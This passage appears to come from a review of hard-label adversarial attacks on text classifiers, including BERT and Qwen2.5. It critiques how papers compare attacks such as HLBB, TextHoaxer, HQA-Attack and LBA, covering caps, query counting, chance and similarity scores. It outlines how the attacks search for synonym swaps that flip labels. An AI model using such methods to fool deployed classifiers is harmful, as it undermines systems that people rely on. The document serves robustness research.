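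Without a cap, the random start can also make a weak attack look strong. In the HLBB paper, TextFooler used BERT's confidence scores and reduced the model's accuracy on AG News to 12.5%. In *TextHoaxer*, TextFooler used only labels but began from the random start, and BERT's accuracy fell to 2.8%. The attack succeeded more often with less information because the random start had already fooled the model.

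The start also varies between papers. In the LBA paper, the shared success rate on MR rose from 90.7% with 50 queries to 93.6% with 100 and 94.6% with 150. One pass over an average 20-word review takes at most 20 queries, so this paper's version of the start probably tries again when the first attempt fails, which the original version does not do. Each extra attempt gives every attack another chance to succeed.

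### What a 10% cap does to short texts

A cap $c$ allows at most $cn$ changes, rounded down, in a text of $n$ words. At 10%, this is 21 changes in an average IMDB review, four in an average news story and two in an average MR review. No changes are allowed in a text with fewer than ten words. Zhu and colleagues require less than 10%, so an attack can succeed only on texts of at least 11 words.

No attack can succeed on these very short texts. If a fifth of the texts have fewer than ten words, the highest possible success rate is 80%. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report how many of their texts are too short.

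The attacked SST-2 texts must have been longer than the eight-word average that both papers list. At that length, most of the dataset could not be attacked successfully, yet LimeAttack succeeded on 42.8% of its SST-2 texts against WordCNN. The successful attacks changed 5.6% of the words on average, or about one word in 18. The eight-word average probably comes from the training data, which contains many short phrases.

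The SNLI results are more puzzling. All five attacks in the LimeAttack paper changed 8.3% or 8.4% of the words, or about one in 12. An average hypothesis has eight words, so changing even one would exceed the cap. If Zhu and colleagues count only the words of the hypothesis, their SNLI results come entirely from unusually long hypotheses. The average length they list, 20 words, seems to include the premise, but if they count those words too, changing one word would usually be a change of about 5%, well below the rates they report.

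In texts of 10 to 19 words, a 10% cap allows at most one change. The attacker must therefore find a single swap that flips the label, which makes success much rarer. On MR with BERT, HLBB succeeded on 91.4% of the reviews under its own rules and on 26.6% under those of Zhu and colleagues.

It also makes a complete search practical. If ten words in a text have 50 synonyms each, testing every possible swap takes 500 queries, half of what Chen and colleagues allow. They don't include such a search, which would find every success possible with these synonyms and so show how close the other attacks come to the maximum.

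### Averaging over successes only

Papers average the share of changed words over successes only, so an attack that also succeeds on difficult texts can look worse than one that fails on them.

Suppose there are 100 texts. Attack A fools the model on 50 easy ones, changing 4% of the words in each. Attack B does exactly the same on those 50, and also fools the model on 30 harder texts by changing 12% of the words. B's average is

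$$\frac{50 \times 4\% + 30 \times 12\%}{80} = 7\%.$$

A's average is 4%, so B looks worse on this measure, although it matches A on every easy text and succeeds on 30 other texts.

Real results show the same pattern. In the OASIS tests on Yelp with DistilBERT, VIWHard changed 1.9% of the words on average and HQA-Attack changed 3.9%. But VIWHard succeeded on 12.5% of the reviews, compared with 73.9% for HQA-Attack, so the averages don't show which attack would change fewer words in the same review.

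Chen and colleagues recognise this problem. They note that weaker versions of their own method often change fewer words because they succeed only on easy texts. On Yahoo Answers with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, their method succeeded on 56.5% of the texts and changed 4.4% of the words. A simpler combination of attacks succeeded on 49.5% and changed 4.1%. If both did equally well on the texts that the simpler combination could handle, the average for the additional texts would be

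$$\frac{56.5 \times 4.4\% - 49.5 \times 4.1\%}{56.5 - 49.5} \approx 6.5\%.$$

A small difference between two averages can therefore hide a group of much more heavily altered texts.

The shared random start avoids most of this bias when there is no cap. The attacks in the HQA-Attack paper have equal success rates, and if they start from the same altered texts, their averages cover the same set of texts. Any difference in the share of words changed then comes from the search. Comparing these averages with those from a paper that uses a cap brings the bias back.

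One solution is to compare two attacks only on the texts where both succeed. Another is to plot the share of all correctly labelled texts that each attack can alter successfully under a range of caps. In the invented example, A and B would both reach 50% at a cap of 5%. At a cap of 12%, A would still be at 50% and B would be at 80%. B is never behind A, and failures lower an attack's share instead of dropping out of the average.

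Chen and colleagues plot such curves for caps from 3% to 12%, on two datasets and two models. Guo and colleagues plot the distribution of the share of words changed, but only for successful adversarial texts. That works for comparing their hard-label attacks, because they all have the same success rate.

### Seven attacks under one set of rules

The OASIS paper, from August 2026, applies the same budget of 1,000 queries, 10% cap and 0.9 similarity threshold to seven attacks. It leaves out HLBB, the usual baseline. On DistilBERT, the successful attacks changed between 1.9% and 7.0% of the words on average, depending on the attack and the dataset. These are the success rates:

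| Attack | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo Answers | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQA-Attack | 43.8% | 32.5% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| TextHoaxer | 36.6% | 27.3% | 45.8% | 63.8% |
| SSPAttack | 36.0% | 23.8% | 46.9% | 58.2% |
| LeapAttack | 18.7% | 15.4% | 36.8% | 52.0% |
| LimeAttack | 31.6% | 12.9% | 30.6% | 19.0% |
| VIWHard | 25.8% | 12.2% | 27.7% | 12.5% |
| TextHacker | 15.1% | 9.8% | 21.8% | 19.0% |

On AG News, HQA-Attack succeeded against DistilBERT on 32.5% of the stories and TextHacker on 9.8%. Without a cap or a similarity threshold, HQA-Attack had left BERT with 2.8% accuracy on this dataset. DistilBERT is unlikely to be so much harder to fool than BERT, so the stricter rules probably explain most of the difference.

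HQA-Attack was the strongest of the seven attacks overall, with the highest success rate in eight of the 12 tests on DistilBERT, WordCNN and WordLSTM and a tie for the highest in another. The order of the other attacks depends heavily on the model. On AG News, LeapAttack came first against WordCNN, with a success rate of 59.1%, but fourth against DistilBERT, with 15.4%.

Chen and colleagues ran these tests to judge their sequence of three attacks, which share one query budget. They chose the sequence with a genetic algorithm that optimized for a higher success rate and a smaller share of changed words, using 100 MR reviews and BERT. Seven attacks allow only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences of three, but the paper calls testing them all impractical. With a population of 30 and ten generations, the genetic algorithm could make about 330 evaluations, although some might be repeats.

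The chosen sequence beat the best single attack in all 12 tests on the three ordinary classifiers, by 0.3 to 15.8 percentage points. However, the search used the same budget, cap and threshold as the final tests, so a different sequence might work better under other rules.

### How a larger budget changes the ranking

The LimeAttack and OASIS papers test four of the same attacks on WordCNN, both with a cap of about 10%, but the OASIS paper allows ten times as many queries and adds the similarity threshold. Each cell gives the LimeAttack paper's success rate, then the OASIS paper's.

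| Attack | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 42.8%, 35.3% | 20.9%, 26.7% | 43.7%, 43.6% |
| LeapAttack | 40.0%, 36.5% | 20.2%, 59.1% | 40.4%, 56.3% |
| TextHoaxer | 38.1%, 34.1% | 15.7%, 53.3% | 39.9%, 66.2% |
| TextHacker | 38.1%, 22.4% | 20.5%, 43.3% | 38.1%, 69.0% |

LimeAttack led on all three datasets in its own paper. In OASIS, it was the weakest of the four attacks on AG News and Yahoo Answers, where it hardly improved while the other three improved greatly. Those three can use the extra queries to restore enough words to get under the cap. Someone who read only one of these papers would get the wrong idea of which attack works best in general.

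On SST-2, all four attacks did worse in OASIS despite its larger query budget. Extra queries help less when the cap allows only one or two changes, and the similarity threshold probably rejected some texts that Zhu and colleagues would have accepted. The two papers may also have used different copies of WordCNN.

It is unclear how strict the similarity threshold of 0.9 is. On SST-2 with BERT, Zhu and colleagues report average similarities of 0.960 to 0.992 for every attack, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject few texts on their scale. It would reject many on the scale used in HQA-Attack's own paper, where the attack's averages against BERT range from 0.738 to 0.892 on the five classification datasets.

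Chen and colleagues don't name the model they use to compute similarity, but it probably gives higher scores than the one in the HQA-Attack paper. On Yelp with WordCNN, HQA-Attack's average similarity was 0.878 in its own paper, but in OASIS 81.4% of its attacks met both the 0.9 similarity threshold and the 10% cap.

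## Query budgets, baselines and repeated runs

Two teams can set the same query budget but allow an attack different amounts of work, because they may count different things as queries. Teams also choose different baseline attacks, and many report only one run. This is partly why an attack can outperform the baselines in every test in its own paper but do worse than other attacks in a later one.

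### What a query count leaves out

The random start takes up to one query per word. For an average MR review, that is up to 20 queries, which is 2% of a budget of 1,000 but 40% of a budget of 50. In the algorithm Yu and colleagues published for TextHacker, the query count starts with the first random swap. Liu and colleagues allow HQA-Attack 1,000 queries, but their analysis of its query use covers only the later steps, so it is unclear whether the 1,000 includes the random start.

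An attack may also send the model the same text more than once. A program that stores every answer can look up the label instead, and the researcher must decide whether a lookup counts as a query. This decision greatly affects HLBB's query count on short texts. In the invented film review, only two words still differ from the original when the genetic search begins. Two parents can therefore have at most four different children, and two of those are copies of the parents. In each generation, HLBB crosses the parents 29 times and checks every child, so at least 27 of the 29 checks repeat a known answer. Over 100 generations, that is at least 2,700 of the 2,900 checks. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues state how they count repeats.

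The query count doesn't include computation on the attacker's own machine. Suppose 13 words of an IMDB review differ from the original when HQA-Attack starts restoring words. If the top-ranked restoration works every time until one word is left, the step takes 13 queries. But HQA-Attack ranks the remaining words again after each restoration, so it also computes 13 + 12 + … + 1 = 91 similarity scores. Yu and colleagues found that HLBB and TextHoaxer, which compute similarity throughout the attack, used seven times as much processor capacity as TextHacker, which doesn't.

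The OASIS search for the best sequence of attacks could use up to about 33 million queries, from about 330 evaluations on 100 reviews with up to 1,000 queries per review. All of these queries go to the attacker's own copy of BERT, so Chen and colleagues reasonably don't count them toward the query budget for the target model.

Query count is the right measure if the attacker pays for each query, or if the target's owner might notice many similar texts. Guo and colleagues give both reasons for keeping budgets small. Running time matters more to someone who attacks their own model to produce training data.

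### LBA, an attack for small budgets

Guo and colleagues published the LBA attack in July 2026. When they test it, they count every query, including those for the random start. They base their budgets on the average number of queries TextFooler needed, which was 110 on MR, 255 on AG News, 406 on Yelp and 733 on IMDB. The smallest budget for each dataset is about half that average and the largest is 18% to 48% above it, so the budgets range from 50 to 150 queries on MR and from 400 to 1,000 on IMDB.

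LBA adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a way of drawing samples from a distribution that is too complex to sample directly. The method moves from one candidate to another, usually towards more probable ones but sometimes towards less probable ones. After the usual random start, LBA repeats these steps:

1. It picks a random position from those that the start changed, and puts a random synonym there.
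2. It scores the new text without querying the model. The score is the product of two numbers. One is based on how often changes at that position have appeared in texts that fooled the model. The other combines similarity, the share of words changed, grammar and perplexity.
3. It compares this score with the current text's and accepts or rejects the new text, with some randomness.
4. It queries the model only if it accepts the text. If the text fools the model, LBA tries to restore original words.

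Unlike LeapAttack and PAT, LBA can change a word again after restoring it. As Guo and colleagues describe it, LBA also moves to an accepted text even if the model labels that text correctly, whereas the older attacks move only to texts that the model mislabels.

Past successes strongly influence the score. LBA turns the success counts into probabilities with an exponential function, so each additional success at a position multiplies its weight by about 2.7. A position with three successes has 7.4 times the weight of a position with one. The quality score probably changes much less when only one word changes.

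One term in the printed formula appears to have the wrong sign. It is 0 when a text has the original's perplexity and 1 when it has the starting text's. Its weight is positive, so it would reward awkward texts. This is probably a misprint, because LBA's texts had lower perplexity than those of the other hard-label attacks.

The table shows the share of words that LBA and the best of the four older hard-label attacks in the same test (HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack) changed when attacking BERT.

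| Dataset | Queries | LBA | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 14.0% | TextHoaxer, 21.6% |
| MR | 100 | 12.4% | HQA-Attack, 16.2% |
| MR | 150 | 12.1% | HQA-Attack, 14.4% |
| AG News | 100 | 14.3% | TextHoaxer, 25.4% |
| AG News | 200 | 13.7% | TextHoaxer, 18.1% |
| AG News | 300 | 12.7% | HQA-Attack, 14.9% |
| Yelp | 200 | 8.2% | TextHoaxer, 17.2% |
| Yelp | 400 | 7.3% | TextHoaxer, 13.7% |
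| Yelp | 600 | 6.6% | TextHoaxer, 11.3% |
| IMDB | 400 | 4.2% | TextHoaxer, 14.1% |
| IMDB | 700 | 3.9% | TextHoaxer, 10.0% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 3.7% | TextHoaxer, 8.8% |

On every dataset, LBA changed fewer words with its smallest query budget than any older attack did with its largest. LBA's lead in similarity was much smaller on short texts. With 150 queries on MR, LBA scored 0.874 and HQA-Attack scored 0.873.

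Guo and colleagues chose the weights in LBA's quality score by testing six settings on MR with BERT and 100 queries, one of the tests in the table. This probably helped LBA on that test, but it can't explain the whole lead, because even the worst of the six settings changed 15.5% of the words, fewer than HQA-Attack's 16.2%. The test of LBA's success counts described earlier probably used 50 queries, not the 100 the paper gives, because the full attack's figures match the 50-query results exactly.

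### The best older attack depends on the budget and the model

TextHoaxer beats HQA-Attack on MR with 50 queries but loses to it with 150. The same reversal happens on AG News as the budget grows.

The target model can reverse the order even when the budget stays the same. These are the shares of words changed on IMDB with 1,000 queries, again from Guo and colleagues:

| Attack | BERT | WordCNN | WordLSTM |
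|---|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | 8.8% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| LeapAttack | 9.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| HQA-Attack | 10.1% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

HQA-Attack is the best of the three against WordCNN and WordLSTM and the worst against BERT. WordCNN and WordLSTM are probably easier to fool with few changes, which would leave HQA-Attack fewer words to work on and let it use more queries on each.

### Who compared with whom

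The table lists the hard-label rivals in each paper's main tests. Several papers also include soft-label attacks.

| Attack | Hard-label rivals |
|---|---|
| HLBB | the attack of Zhao and colleagues, on SNLI only |
| TextHoaxer | HLBB |
| LeapAttack | HLBB, TextHoaxer |
| TextHacker | HLBB, TextHoaxer |
| PAT | HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack |
| SSPAttack | HLBB, TextHoaxer |
| HQA-Attack | HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack |
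| LimeAttack | HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, TextHacker |
| LBA (2026) | HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, HQA-Attack |
| OASIS (2026) | TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, TextHacker, SSPAttack, HQA-Attack, LimeAttack, VIWHard |

Almost every paper in the table uses HLBB and TextHoaxer as baselines, but none of the later ones tests PAT. Yu and colleagues include two soft-label attacks because, they say, few hard-label ones exist, yet they don't test TextDecepter, which they describe as a hard-label attack.

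HQA-Attack does not test or cite TextHacker, which had appeared the year before, or SSPAttack, which the same researchers had developed. Omitting SSPAttack matters more because HQA-Attack keeps much of its design. HQA-Attack's large leads over TextHoaxer and LeapAttack therefore include gains that SSPAttack had already made. In the 2026 tests, HQA-Attack outperforms both omitted attacks in most cases, so including them might not have changed which attack came first.

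A similar gap remains in a 2026 paper by Guo and colleagues. They cite TextCheater, a 2023 hard-label attack that also aims to save queries and that several of them worked on, but they don't test it.

### TextHoaxer or LeapAttack?

In their own papers, TextHoaxer, SSPAttack, HQA-Attack and LimeAttack came first among the hard-label attacks in all 69 of the main tests. A comparison of two older attacks in somebody else's paper is more informative, since the researchers have less interest in which of the two wins. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack appear together in five papers:

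| Tests by | Conditions | Measure | Which attack did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues (PAT) | run until they stop improving, BERT | similarity | LeapAttack in 5 of 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 queries, three models | similarity | TextHoaxer in 16 of 18 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 queries, 10% cap, BERT | success rate | LeapAttack in 6 of 7 |
| Guo and colleagues | smallest budgets, BERT | words changed | TextHoaxer in 4 of 4 |
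| Guo and colleagues | largest budgets, BERT | words changed | two each |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 queries, 10% cap, three ordinary classifiers | success rate | TextHoaxer in 9 of 12 |
| Chen and colleagues | the same, two versions of Qwen2.5 | success rate | LeapAttack in 8 of 8 |

The PAT tests are not independent, because the team that ran them also developed LeapAttack and TextHoaxer. Across all the tests, there is no general answer to which attack is better. Part of the pattern fits how the attacks work, since LeapAttack uses five queries per changed word to estimate a direction and so needs a larger budget, while TextHoaxer improves quickly and then levels off. But this doesn't explain why LeapAttack does better with only 100 queries in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, or why it leads on Qwen2.5 by 6 to 23 points.

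### When rivals run the baselines

The HQA-Attack paper reports that LeapAttack does slightly worse than HLBB on MR with BERT, with a similarity of 0.616 compared with 0.625, and 14.6% of words changed compared with 14.5%. The LeapAttack paper had reported that LeapAttack outperformed HLBB with far fewer queries. In its tests on MR with BERT, LeapAttack reached a similarity of 0.680 after 750 queries, much better than its result in the HQA-Attack paper, where it was allowed more queries.

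The tests by Guo and colleagues support LeapAttack's team on this point. With 150 queries on MR, LeapAttack changed 14.7% of the words and HLBB changed 24.1%. Liu and colleagues probably took the HLBB figures in the HQA-Attack paper from the TextHoaxer paper. That paper came out before LeapAttack, so they would have had to run LeapAttack themselves. The HLBB and LeapAttack rows may therefore reflect different set-ups. Unfamiliarity with LeapAttack is a less likely explanation, because Fenglong Ma worked on both LeapAttack and HQA-Attack.

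The LeapAttack and HQA-Attack papers both report that LeapAttack had lower similarity than HLBB on SNLI, so their disagreement doesn't extend to every dataset.

Tuning can also favour the new attack. Maheshwary and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset for choosing HLBB's settings, which keeps tuning separate from testing. Guo and colleagues describe tuning only for LBA. HLBB's usual population of 30 was designed for searches without a query limit, and a smaller one might do better with 50 queries. In the TextHacker tests, a smaller population greatly helped one genetic attack but lowered HLBB's success rate, so the best setting is hard to predict.

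### How much could be chance

A hard-label attack makes random choices from its first swap onwards, so two runs on the same texts can give different results. Yu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues average their results over five runs, and Chen and colleagues over three. The HLBB, HQA-Attack and LBA papers don't mention repeated runs. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues give standard deviations, so readers can't tell how much their runs differed. Zhu and colleagues give significance tests in their preprint.

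A soft-label study gives some idea of how much results may vary between runs. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, ran a simple random attack on BERT seven times. On MR without similarity limits, the attack succeeded on 68.3% of texts (standard deviation 1.8 points) and changed 50.6% of words (standard deviation 1.0 points). The success rate varied less on SNLI (standard deviation 0.4 points).

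If hard-label attacks vary by similar amounts, many published differences are too small to interpret. In the LBA tests on MR with 100 queries, for example, TextHoaxer changed 16.91% of the words and LeapAttack 16.96%. The reversal in ranking between TextHoaxer and HQA-Attack is more convincing, because the gap is 3.6 points at 50 queries and it also occurs on AG News.

Averaging several runs reduces the effect of the attack's random choices, but not the effect of which texts the researchers happened to pick. Suppose that two attacks are tried on the same $n$ texts, that only the first succeeds on $b$ of them, and that only the second succeeds on $c$. The difference in success rate and its approximate standard error are

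$$\frac{b - c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}.$$

If two attacks disagree on 100 of 1,000 texts, the standard error of the gap between their scores is $\sqrt{100}/1{,}000$, or one percentage point. A lead of less than about two points could easily be due to chance. The smallest lead in the OASIS tests on ordinary classifiers was 0.3 points, or about three texts in a thousand.

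Papers seldom report $b$ and $c$, although any team that attacks the same texts with both methods could count them. Chen and colleagues come closest by showing how much the attacks' successes overlap, but they do this for only 100 texts and use shades of colour instead of numbers.

Giving every attack the same starting texts removes another source of chance. Guo and colleagues report identical success rates for all five hard-label attacks, which suggests that the attacks shared their starting texts and not just the method for generating them. The comparison still depends on one random draw, though. Different starting texts might suit another attack better, especially LBA, which can change only the positions where the starting text differs from the original.

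### Separating the search from the synonyms

Research on soft-label attacks had identified many of these problems before HLBB appeared. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that new attacks often come with new synonyms or new limits, so a higher success rate may have nothing to do with the search method. The paper separates the search method from the search space (which texts the attack may produce) and the query budget.

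They ran ten versions of the search on BERT and an LSTM, with three sources of synonyms. On MR with BERT, the choice of synonyms usually mattered much more than the choice of search. With counter-fitted vectors and strict limits on similarity, the ten versions succeeded on 17.0% to 21.8% of the texts. With synonyms from HowNet, the database that PSO uses, they succeeded on 48.8% to 82.4%.

Complicated searches rarely raised success rates enough to justify their extra queries. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues used more queries than a beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons but had a higher success rate in only one. PSO's success rate was on average 1.2% higher than the beam search's, but PSO used more than six times as many queries.

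As with the hard-label attacks, how the methods compared depended on the query budget. On Yelp and MR, methods that rank words before replacing them did well with few queries, but slower searches overtook them as the budget grew. Replacing words in random order did better than ranking them by deletion only at the smallest budgets, because ranking takes one query per word.

Maheshwary and colleagues followed this advice in their 2021 soft-label attack, which they compared with four others in three search spaces. The main hard-label comparisons often use the same synonyms for every attack within a paper, but they rarely test whether different synonyms would change how the attacks rank.

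### How well simple choices work

Berger and colleagues tried to improve soft-label attacks by estimating gradients. Their method samples neighbouring words, measures how each one changes the model's confidence, and combines the differences between word vectors into a direction. LeapAttack later used a similar method with labels instead of confidence scores.

The estimates helped little. On the MR dataset, under strict limits, the attack succeeded on 20.4% of the texts, compared with 20.6% for an ordinary greedy search and 22.0% for PSO. So Berger and colleagues also tried choosing replacement words at random, or always taking the farthest or the closest allowed word. Going through the text repeatedly and trying random words succeeded on 17.3% of the texts and took an average of 15 queries, compared with 2,456 for PSO.

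The limits left very few replacement words to try. A replacement had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original word, and the average word in the counter-fitted vectors has only 0.72 such neighbours. Berger and colleagues conclude that the limits were too strict, and the models too easy to fool, for the tests to distinguish good search methods from bad ones.

Without the limits, repeated random choice was enough to fool the model on 98.7% of MR texts with 16 queries. But it changed 37.5% of the words, while the greedy search changed only 9.2%.

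### What carries over to attacks that see only labels

Yoo and colleagues' advice to hold the search space and query budget constant applies equally to hard-label attacks, but their ranking of search methods does not, because all of those methods use confidence scores. A greedy search, for example, picks the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most, and a hard-label attacker can't see that score.

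Berger and colleagues' random attack also uses the scores, since it keeps a new word only if the word lowers the model's confidence in the correct label relative to the other labels. The closest equivalent in a hard-label attack is the random start, which keeps every swap. Like the random attack, it usually fools the model quickly and changes many words.

Every new attack should also be compared with a simple random baseline that has the same query budget. Hard-label papers have come close to this when testing components of their own attacks, such as the random choice of synonyms in HQA-Attack and the random search in TextHacker. Both did well enough to suggest that a random search that is good at restoring original words would be a strong baseline.

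In one pass over MR texts without limits, always choosing the farthest of the 50 nearest words succeeded on 78.3% of the texts and changed 27.1% of the words, while random choice succeeded on 68.3% and changed 50.6%. Starting from the farthest synonyms might therefore also work better than a random start in a hard-label attack, and this would be worth testing because finding them takes no queries. The benefit could be smaller without scores to decide which swaps to keep, and the more distant synonyms could damage the meaning.

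Shared software would make such experiments easier. Both soft-label studies used TextAttack, an open-source toolkit with separate modules for the search, the replacements and the limits, so a researcher can change one and keep the others. OpenAttack is a similar toolkit. Both toolkits first appeared in 2020, before any of the attacks in the table of rivals, so their original versions could not include those attacks. The HLBB, TextHacker and HQA-Attack teams each released their code separately, so a researcher comparing these attacks must check that each program handles synonyms, starting texts and repeated queries in the same way.

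## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

When an attack changes the classifier's label, the new label is a mistake only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. If an attack turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one and the classifier's label changes to match, the classifier is right. The success rates in the previous sections therefore overstate how often the attacks cause mistakes, by an amount that depends on how often the alterations change the true label.

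### What makes an adversarial text valid

Let $y$ be the true label of the original text and $h(x')$ the label that a careful reader would give the altered text $x'$. A valid adversarial text meets two conditions:

$$f(x') \neq y \qquad \text{and} \qquad h(x') = y.$$

An attack checks with every query whether the classifier's label has changed, but a person has to check whether the text's true label has stayed the same. If an attack has a success rate $s$ and a share $v$ of its adversarial texts keep their true label, its valid success rate is $s \times v$.

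The second condition also matters to developers who retrain a model on adversarial texts, one of the main uses Liu and colleagues suggest for HQA-Attack. The developer gives each altered text its original label, so if the true label has changed, the model learns from a wrong label.

Keeping the label is a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning. A long review can lose the meaning of several sentences and still be clearly favourable. An altered text can also keep both its label and its meaning but read so oddly that a person would notice.

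### Published examples

The papers print a few of their adversarial texts, probably not the worst ones. The last column is a judgement of how most readers would label each altered text.

| Attack | Original wording | New wording | Change in the model's label | Does the true label survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQA-Attack | "so enamored of her own creation" | "so enthralled of her own creation" | negative to positive | yes |
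| HQA-Attack | "cartel kingpin" | "cartel studs" | world news to sport (BERT) | yes, but the phrase is nonsense |
| HLBB | "not necessarily for kids" | "not definitely for kids" | negative to positive, as printed | unclear which label was true |
| TextHoaxer | "intense" film | "ponderous" film | positive to negative | probably, but the praise is weaker |
| LBA | "top notch" service | "top buttocks" service | positive to negative | yes, but no reader would miss the change |

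The "enthralled" example is the best of these. The review complains that someone can't see how insufferable a character is, and changing one of its 17 words doesn't soften the complaint, so BERT's new label, positive, is wrong. The change only harms the grammar, because "enthralled" takes "by" rather than "of".

The "kingpin" story is about witnesses in a drug trial. HQA-Attack also changed an earlier "kingpin" to "punisher". Readers would still file the story under world news, so BERT (sport) and WordLSTM (business) both misclassified it. Liu and colleagues present it as a text on which three models make different mistakes, but the third model, WordCNN, correctly classified it as world news.

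Their other example of this kind has a different problem, a questionable label. In this news story about gene therapy, the attack changed "children" to the French word "enfants". All three models classified the altered story as science and technology, while the dataset labels it world news. Many readers would agree with the models, and probably would have before the attack. In such cases, a flipped label is better evidence of a problem in the dataset than of a weakness in the classifier.

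Maheshwary and colleagues print the "necessarily" example as a change from negative to positive. The full sentence calls the film "weird, wonderful", so most readers would call both versions positive. The two adverbs are also fairly close in meaning after "not". If the printed labels are correct, the attack moved the model from a doubtful label to a sensible one. The example is a real success for the attack only if the labels were printed in reverse.

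*TextHoaxer* offers "ponderous" as a replacement for "intense" in a sentence that praises an "effective film about loneliness". Calling a film ponderous criticizes it as heavy and dull, so a classifier should be less confident that the altered sentence is positive.

Guo and colleagues print the restaurant review with "top buttocks" in a comparison meant to show that LBA's texts are more fluent than its rivals'. The rivals' versions are worse. TextHoaxer changed the reviewer's recommendation from "would be the enchiladas" to "couldnt be the enchiladas", which reverses it. LeapAttack replaced "really good" with "truthfully adequate" and "mexican" with an ethnic slur. All these substitutes came from lists of supposed synonyms.

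### Similarity as both goal and measure

Most hard-label papers report a USE similarity score as evidence that the altered text keeps its meaning, which is the same score that attacks such as HLBB, TextHoaxer and HQA-Attack try to maximise. A high final score therefore shows that the search worked, but it is weaker evidence that a reader would find the same meaning in both texts.

Any automatic score has some error, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to choose one whose score is too high. Suppose 50 candidate texts are equally close to the original in meaning, but the encoder's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of the 50 scores will be too high by about $2.25\sigma$ on average. With a $\sigma$ of 0.02, that is 0.045, which is enough to matter when attacks differ by a few hundredths. Real errors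 are not independent, because the candidates share most of their words, so the true effect could be smaller.

LBA has this problem with other measures too. Its quality score weights the share of words changed at 0.50, USE similarity at 0.25, grammatical errors at 0.15 and perplexity at 0.10. Guo and colleagues then grade the attacks on the same four measures, using USE, LanguageTool and GPT-2 both to calculate the score and to grade the attacks. In the OASIS tests, Chen and colleagues also measure similarity with the same module they use to decide whether an adversarial text is acceptable.

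A simple safeguard would be to score the finished texts with a second sentence encoder that none of the attacks had used. The HLBB, TextHoaxer, HQA-Attack and LBA papers report no such test.

The human tests of TextHoaxer and TextHacker suggest that readers may not notice gains in USE similarity. People ranked TextHoaxer equal to HLBB, although TextHoaxer had higher similarity scores. They rated TextHacker's texts closest to the originals, although its scores on IMDB were the lowest of the three. Both results are weak evidence because each test used only 20 original texts.

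### Similarity scores that don't match

The similarity score is a rough guide at best, and it is hard to compare between papers. For the TextHoaxer attack on BERT with the MR dataset, Liu and colleagues report a similarity of 67.3% with 11.9% of the words changed, the same figures as in the *TextHoaxer* paper. Guo and colleagues report 85.3% with 15.8% changed.

Changing more of a text should usually make it less similar to the original. A different choice of reviews or synonyms could break that pattern, but a gap of 18 points in the opposite direction suggests that the papers calculate the score differently. All three name the Universal Sentence Encoder, but only Guo and colleagues give the formula, an ordinary cosine. The other two papers describe the score in words.

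A note in the code of TextAttack shows how one encoder can produce very different scores. Its developers found that TextFooler's program was meant to convert the angle $\theta$ between two text vectors into a score, but left out a division by $\pi$. Three formulas are therefore possible for the same pair of texts:

| Angle $\theta$, in radians | Cosine, $\cos\theta$ | Angular similarity, $1 - \theta/\pi$ | Without the division, $1 - \theta$ |
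|---|---|---|---|
| 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.896 | 0.673 |
| 0.550 | 0.853 | 0.825 | 0.450 |

If TextHoaxer's 0.673 came from the last formula, its cosine would be about 0.947. The texts with fewer changed words would then have the higher similarity, as one would expect. (The conversion is approximate, because the published figures are averages over many texts.)

The same conversion also helps explain a much lower score. In the HQA-Attack paper, the random start on MR with WordCNN changed 39.2% of the words and scored 0.182, which would become a cosine of 0.684. In the LBA paper, HLBB's texts for the same dataset and type of model had 24.6% of the words changed and a cosine of 0.739 at the smallest budget. The converted score looks as if it could be on the same scale as 0.739, unlike the original 0.182.

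This explanation is still unconfirmed. The note is about TextFooler's program and does not show which formula the HLBB, TextHoaxer or HQA-Attack programs use. All three teams released their code, so anyone could find out by scoring one pair of texts with each program.

Another setting, the similarity window, is an unlikely cause. The published commands for HLBB, from Maheshwary and colleagues, set it to 40, which is apparently the number of words the program compares. An average MR review has 20 words, so the window would normally cover the whole review.

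Passing a similarity check may be weaker evidence of preserved meaning than it seems. TextAttack's version of TextFooler compares windows of 15 words and skips the check for shorter texts. It compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so small changes in meaning can add up. TextAttack's developers found that TextFooler's minimum similarity between a word and its replacement was 0.5 in practice, although the paper gave 0.7.

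### Three human checks of HLBB

Human readers avoid the circularity. Three papers asked people to label IMDB reviews that HLBB had altered to fool BERT, and obtained very different results:

| Paper | Query budget | Words changed | Reviews judged | Judges | Original label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | none stated | 3.1% | a random quarter of the adversarial texts | number not given | 96% |
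| HQA-Attack | not stated for this check | 5.6% in the main tests | 50 | 10 | 84.4% |
| LBA | 700 | 19.9% | 50 | 10 | 64.4% |

These figures greatly affect the valid success rate. In its own paper, HLBB fooled BERT on 98.9% of the IMDB reviews, and if 96% of those kept their label, its valid success rate was about 95%. In the LBA tests with 700 queries, the same calculation gives 88.8% × 64.4%, or about 57%.

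Part of the explanation may be that HLBB changes more words when it has fewer queries, and readers then lose track of the original opinion. But the other attacks don't follow this pattern on IMDB. Readers gave HQA-Attack's texts the original label 88.6% of the time in Liu and colleagues' test and 88.3% in Guo and colleagues' test, even though the share of words changed rose from 3.6% to 14.0%. For TextHoaxer, the share of words changed about doubled, and the share of labels kept rose slightly, from 85.4% to 88.6%.

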